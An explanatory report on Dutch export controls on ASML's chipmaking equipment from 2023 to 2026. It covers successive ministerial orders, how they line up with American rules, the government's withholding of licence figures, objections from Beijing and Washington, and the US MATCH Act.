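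She gave the same account of American influence to two MPs from the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, who asked which further restrictions Washington wanted and whether American companies would profit from them. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA)* (2024), she called the September measure a national decision based on national security. She said the government kept in touch with the United States to make policy effective and protect Dutch companies from unfair competition. She wanted closer European coordination on export controls but would not transfer national powers to the EU.

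Klever was a little more open about the influence of other countries' rules when she introduced a separate control list for other sensitive technologies. In her letter of 18 October, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Klever, 2024), she again gave national security as the main reason, but added that the measures could preserve a level playing field, since other countries had announced and introduced similar ones.

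In November a US House committee sent written questions to five large makers of chip equipment, including ASML, about their sales to China. Klever told parliament on 18 December, in a reply published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister president* (2024), that it was up to ASML how to answer. She also acknowledged that ASML was bound by American rules as well as Dutch ones because it had sites in the United States. Dassen asked whether she would consider the EU's anti-coercion instrument, which is meant to counter economic pressure from other countries. She saw no reason to, because the Netherlands took its own measures based on its own security concerns.

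Dassen had also asked whether Klever expected further American restrictions on ASML's machines. She left it to the United States to comment on its rules. She mentioned neither the large package Washington had published on 2 December nor the Dutch order she would sign 26 days later.

### The American rule of December 2024

The new American rule aimed to limit China's ability to make advanced chips and reached further into other countries' industries than the zero threshold had. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, although companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of it.

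A "foreign direct product" rule applies American law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The new version for chipmaking equipment also covered foreign machines that contained a component made that way. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) concluded that a machine containing any chip made with American-designed equipment was likely to meet this test. Modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, so few foreign manufacturers could expect to fall outside the rule.

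The rule exempted many allied exporters from the licence requirements. According to Covington, the exemption covered companies in countries that were on an American list or had controls and licensing policy equivalent to America's, but not companies with their headquarters or parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Netherlands is on the list, so ASML's exports from Veldhoven did not need an American licence under these new provisions. Goods that ASML shipped from its American sites still fell under American law.

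For countries not on the list, this condition was stricter than the one in 734.4(a)(3). A country also had to decide on licences in a similar way, whereas before it only had to have the item on a control list. Dutch exporters did not have to meet the new condition, but it shows what Washington was now asking of its partners.

ASML (2024) said on the day of publication that it was still assessing the implications but did not expect the rule to change its long-term scenarios.

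### The order of January 2025

Klever signed her second order on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. This time she gave companies until 1 April to prepare. The annex to the Dutch government's order added:

- **Wafer inspection tools** that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers at least 300 mm across, using short-wavelength light or certain kinds of electron beam.
- **Overlay and focus measurement tools** accurate to 0.5 nm or better, if they switch wavelength within 25 milliseconds or fit into the equipment that coats and develops the wafer's light-sensitive layer.
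- **Computational lithography software** for DUV masks. Chipmakers use it to predict how a pattern will print and adjust the mask in advance.
- **Upgrades** that raise the number of wafers a controlled immersion machine processes per hour by at least 1 percent.
- **Deposition tools** of seven further kinds, including equipment for laying down molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time.
- **Cleaning tools** of two kinds, for removing residues and oxides from a wafer's surface.

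She also broadened the 2023 entry for epitaxy tools by dropping the condition that they keep a high vacuum or inert atmosphere between steps.

The upgrades and software matter because Chinese factories already own many immersion machines. Better software can improve what those machines print, and making the machines faster lets the factories produce more chips without importing new machines.

Klever's public explanation covered only some of the new controls. AFP's *Dutch and US tighten controls on advanced chips tech* (2025) reported her saying that they were aimed at specific measuring and inspection equipment, which carried more security risks than before if exported without control. Yet nine of the thirteen new equipment and software entries cover deposition or cleaning tools, which matter less to ASML than to other manufacturers. Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions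 on chip equipment* named ASMI, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, as another company affected.

The order's overlap with the American rule of six weeks earlier is probably not a coincidence. According to Covington, Washington had also added computational lithography software, software that makes controlled DUV machines more productive, and technology that raises their output by more than 1 percent. In her explanatory note, Klever referred to the latest technological insights and the exceptional Dutch position in the chip supply chain, but did not mention the American rule.

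Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* interpreted the order as a repeat of September, meant to ensure that ASML applied for export licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The evidence for that is weaker this time. The American rule already listed the Netherlands as exempt, so Dutch exporters did not have to wait for a matching Dutch control. Washington may have listed the Netherlands because it expected such a control to follow, but neither government has published an agreement saying so. Judging by the published rules, the January order looks more like alignment with American policy than a transfer of authority.

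ASML told AFP that it saw "no additional impact" beyond what it had reported in December. The cabinet was meanwhile spending heavily to keep the company's growth in the Netherlands. In a letter of 27 May 2025, a week before she left office, Klever and other ministers reported on Project Beethoven, for which the state, the region and the industry had set aside 2.51 billion euros up to 2030 (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

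### The sales missing from the public figures

Two days after Klever published the January order, Reuters revealed that the government left most of ASML's licensed sales to China out of its public figures on dual-use exports. The foreign ministry confirmed the policy and said it began in September 2023, when Schreinemacher's order took effect, according to the report in The Edge Malaysia. Klever had therefore inherited the policy, and her ministry defended it.

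The official figures for 2023 showed 253 million euros in dual-use goods for China, the sixth-largest destination, slightly behind Switzerland. Reuters calculated that China would have come first if the figures had included ASML's dual-use sales. ASML publishes its total sales to China, worth more than 7 billion dollars in 2024, but does not break them down by type of machine. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from either source how much of ASML's equipment for China needed a licence.

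The ministry said it had to disclose licences for goods that the EU considers sensitive, such as EUV machines, but not for those on the Dutch list. It withheld the figures for the Dutch list because readers could easily trace them to specific companies and learn commercially sensitive information. That concern is reasonable because so few companies make the equipment, but it applies at least as strongly to EUV machines, which only ASML makes. The legal difference between the two lists therefore explains the policy better than commercial secrecy does.

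Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that monitors arms exports, criticised the policy. He argued that disclosure prevents conflict by helping countries assess each other's military capabilities accurately. "It's in nobody's interest to increase the level of secrecy," he said. Parliament relies on the same reports, so MPs who want to know whether the controls are strict have no figures on the results, only the ministers' assurance that they judge each case separately.

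### What became of the orders

When the longer EU list took effect in November 2025, State Secretary Aukje de Vries removed from the Dutch list the items that were now on both (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). Customs converted existing Dutch licences for those items into EU licences with the same remaining term and value.

All five kinds of equipment in Schreinemacher's 2023 order, including the immersion machines, moved to the EU list. Everything Klever had added to the chip equipment list remained under Dutch controls, including the 1.50–2.40 nm machines and the 1 percent rule for upgrades. But the EU adopted all of her separate October 2024 list, so De Vries could withdraw the Dutch version.

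The move should have changed what the government discloses. By the ministry's own reasoning, it must now report licences for the NXT:2000i and later models because they are on the EU list, but it can still leave out those for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The November order does not mention disclosure, however, and it is unclear whether the public figures have changed.

The government does not appear to have amended the Dutch list again in 2026. Servicing became an issue again that year, however. The cabinet told parliament, in answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that an American bill could require licences for maintaining machines already delivered, with applications refused by default.

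## Why do Beijing and Washington both object to the Dutch controls?

China's government regards the Dutch export controls as American policy carried out by the Netherlands. Many members of the US Congress think the controls give Chinese chipmakers too much freedom to buy and maintain ASML's machines. Dutch ministers have given both the same basic answer, that the Netherlands decides for itself. In 2026 the American objection became the greater threat to ASML because it came with a bill that could override the Dutch trade minister.

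### Beijing's complaint

On 20 March 2023, twelve days after Schreinemacher announced her plan to control immersion machines, *Het Financieele Dagblad* published a warning to the Dutch cabinet from China's ambassador, Tan Jian. The headline used the term "ASML boycott", which was too strong for a licence requirement. Parliament's trade committee asked Schreinemacher to respond.

In her reply of 21 April, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Schreinemacher, 2023), she wrote that Tan's statements were his own responsibility. She said the cabinet valued respectful and constructive communication between countries and was raising its concerns about that in this case too. She described the planned measures as country-neutral and said her government was discussing them with other countries, including China. She put trade between the Netherlands and China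 at 73 billion euros in 2021 and expected the Chinese market to remain an important source of income for Dutch companies. The Netherlands would therefore keep talking to Chinese officials to explain its reasons and clear up misunderstandings.

The letter addresses Tan's tone more directly than the charge that the Dutch were acting for Washington, and it does not mention the United States. Schreinemacher used the trade figure as a reason to keep talking, not to soften the controls, and she signed the order two months later.

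After Klever extended the controls in September 2024, China's Commerce Ministry expressed "dissatisfaction" and accused the United States of coercing other countries into tighter controls to maintain "its global hegemony", according to van Gerven's *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (2024). There is good evidence that the United States pressured the Netherlands from 2018 onwards. But Klever's order was an odd occasion for the complaint, since for China's advanced factories it mostly replaced an American licence requirement with a Dutch one. Factories making older kinds of chips had a stronger grievance, because the American rule had not applied to them.

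By July 2026 Beijing was directing its criticism at Washington. It denounced a move in Congress to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, one of them aimed at allied makers of chip equipment (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

All of these were protests. In 2025 China did block exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. But that dispute began with the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia, not with the lithography controls, so it shows that China could retaliate, not that it did so over ASML.

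### ASML's sales to China

ASML's revenue from China makes it hard to argue that the controls harm normal trade. The company earned 27 billion euros there over three years from selling and maintaining machines, according to figures from the broadcaster NOS in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). This was between 26 and 36 percent of ASML's total revenue. China could still object that its chipmakers could not buy the machines they most wanted.

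For American critics, the same revenue is evidence that the controls leave too much open. The shares reported since 2022 show how uneven the trade has been:

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | 34% |
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 24% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | Nearly half |
| Three years to mid-2026 (NOS) | 26–36% |
| 2026, ASML's expectation | About 20% |

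The quarterly figures swing too widely to measure the effect of policy. China's share was high in early 2022 and low a year later, both before any Dutch control on immersion machines. But the jump during 2023 fits the early buying that Bloomberg reported. Sander Tordoir, an economist at a European think tank, attributed a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a "buying spree" at ASML "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, he pointed out that each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so a few dozen orders can move a whole country's trade statistics.

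The stockpile weakens the controls for years, which helps explain why American lawmakers now want to restrict servicing as well as sales.

China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that ASML expects it to be around 20 percent in 2026. The value of sales to China may have changed much less. ASML's total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were a record 11.7 billion euros because of demand driven by AI. A fifth of that is 2.3 billion, or a little over 9 billion a year at the same pace, which is close to the average for the previous three years. A record quarter probably overstates the year, but China's share seems to have fallen more because sales grew elsewhere than because ASML sold less to China.

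### Parts for customers with alleged defence ties

Revenue figures do not identify the customers. For a December 2025 investigation, reporters from the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* identified five ASML shipments in 2024 to Chinese customers with alleged links to China's defence industry. They asked ASML whether it knew of those links, what the products were and whether it had obtained licences. NOS (2025) published the correspondence.

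ASML replied that the list contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence under any export controls or sanctions. It would not discuss customers. It also argued that a supplier cannot judge whether a particular Chinese chipmaker should be under export control, because governments are responsible for national security. *Nieuwsuur* then asked whether ASML felt responsible for deliveries that could strengthen China's military. ASML said it exports only items that have a valid licence or that the Dutch government has decided do not need one.

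If ASML described the parts correctly, the shipments did not break the equipment controls. They do show a limit of controls based on lists of goods, because the minister does not routinely assess the buyers or end users of unlisted parts.

ASML also argued in its defence that it sells Chinese chipmakers old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips. That is hard to reconcile with Klever's reason for controlling the older immersion machines in 2024, which was that they too could help make advanced chips.

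### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026. His office presented it as a way to close critical gaps in export controls, in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The advocacy group FDD Action located the gap in the Netherlands and Japan in its endorsement, *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026).

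Supporters of the bill also argue that when China can buy from foreign suppliers what American companies may not sell, the American companies lose business without any gain in security. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions this competitive disadvantage and identifies ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

Baumgartner rewrote the bill within three weeks. This table compares the original, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with the version he put to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

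| | Original | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| **Time for allies to match American controls** | 150 days | 240 days |
| **Possible extension** | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| **Equipment** | All immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", and many other tools | "Key chokepoint" equipment, which American officials would identify in a 90-day review |
| **Licence decisions** | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
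| **Servicing at listed Chinese factories** | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

The words "regardless of overlay" would have removed the overlay distinction on which the Dutch list is based. Even the NXT:1965Ci, which falls just outside the Dutch list, would have been controlled. The original text also defined servicing broadly enough to include remote software updates, training and troubleshooting.

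The committee version would work in four steps:

1. American officials list the equipment, and the Chinese factories making advanced chips, that warrant controls.
2. They ask allied governments to restrict the equipment throughout China, and to refuse almost everything else for the listed factories.
3. By day 240 they either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has done so or name the countries that have not.
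4. Unless they can certify all of them, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to exports from the countries that have not complied.

In the fourth step, the department could abolish the exemptions allied countries now have under American rules, including the one the Netherlands received in December 2024. It could also restrict the use of American components in foreign machines. Officials would write directly to the chief executives of the companies concerned, setting out their legal obligations and the penalties.

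If Congress passed this version in December 2026, the 240 days would run out in August 2027, or in October with the extension. The bill's drafters acknowledge that China could use an extension to stockpile. Even without one, the deadline is longer than the almost six months' notice Schreinemacher gave in 2023. Stockpiling is less of a danger this time because most immersion machines already need a Dutch licence, so the minister could refuse a rush of orders.

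The Netherlands could avoid American controls by adopting its own. In 2024 Klever only had to put a machine on a control list, but the Dutch government would now also have to refuse licences by default, or follow a policy with "the same practical effect". Its order might still be worded to apply to all countries, but it could no longer weigh each Chinese application freely. If American officials later concluded that Dutch licensing practice had weakened the controls, they would have to reimpose American ones within 60 days.

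The bill would probably not have closed the gap that *Nieuwsuur* reported. Its strictest rules for parts apply to factories involved in making advanced chips, and a defence-linked customer can buy generic parts without owning such a factory.

### Support in Congress

The bill has bipartisan support. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer sponsor a Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House committee advanced Baumgartner's bill on 22 April, and it has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

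Supporters of the MATCH Act then hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Attaching the MATCH Act would avoid a separate vote on it in each house and make it hard for opponents to stop.

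On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip export bills that lawmakers wanted in the defence package (Politico, cited in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's approval was the last that supporters needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and congressional leaders had already agreed to include three bills. A vote was due in mid-December. The final package's wording could still differ from the April text, and neither house had yet given it final approval.

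### Sjoerdsma's answers

In June 2026, less than four months after Sjoerd Sjoerdsma became Dutch trade minister, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China in breach of the controls. This was a more serious accusation than selling too much. ASML denied it, and the American officials who made it published no evidence.

Sjoerdsma called the Dutch checks "ontzettend robuust", or incredibly robust, in Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). He would not discuss individual cases but said the government acts immediately when a company breaks the rules and was taking no action at the time. This implied he did not believe the accusation. His statement does not prove the checks are robust, and the government publishes too little about its licence decisions for outsiders to judge.

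Four days later Sjoerdsma was in Washington to argue against the MATCH Act. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", he said, and coercion made cooperation hard to justify. He also said the matter concerned the core of the Dutch economy and its earning capacity, and Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML* (2026) quotes him as saying "Daar gaan we zelf over" ("that is for us to decide"). Klever had insisted that security was decisive and had kept economic interests in the background, but Sjoerdsma openly cited them alongside sovereignty.

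On the same visit, on 23 June, he signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members. The Netherlands had attended the launch in December 2025 but waited to sign until the day the European Commission did, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The cabinet hoped to show Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough, but joining did not stop the bill. Joining was consistent with Sjoerdsma's objection to coercion, since the Dutch had chosen to cooperate.

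Gore-Langton also said that ending maintenance of ASML's machines in China could stall a large part of world chip production, much as the Nexperia dispute had left carmakers short of chips. Beijing's warning about global supply chains reflects a similar concern, although the two governments disagree about the controls already in force.

The Dutch government objected more strongly in the autumn. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He was working with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU, and the cabinet was preparing in case it passed.

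He warned MPs that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, which is possible but the worst case. The original bill exempted existing foreign-owned factories in China, and much depends on which machines American officials would put on their list, so estimates of the damage vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to 9 billion dollars, which would be most of ASML's Chinese business. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's total 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese sales of the less advanced machines to dry up if the bill became law.

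The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December. On 7 December Sjoerdsma's ministry said he would leave a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for Washington and miss the royal couple's state visit to Qatar. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma met spoed naar VS om ASML-exportbeperking* (2026) reported that he was due to hold talks on 9 and 10 December. In trend.at's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026), a spokeswoman said his programme was still changing, but he wanted to reach "all influential people" with a stake in the bill.

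Before his trip to the US, Sjoerdsma said of the Match Act, "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). He added that the Netherlands sets its own security policy and that Dutch companies decide which countries they export to. But ASML had told *Nieuwsuur* a year earlier that the Dutch government determines what the company may export. ASML's description is more accurate for the immersion machines at the centre of the dispute.
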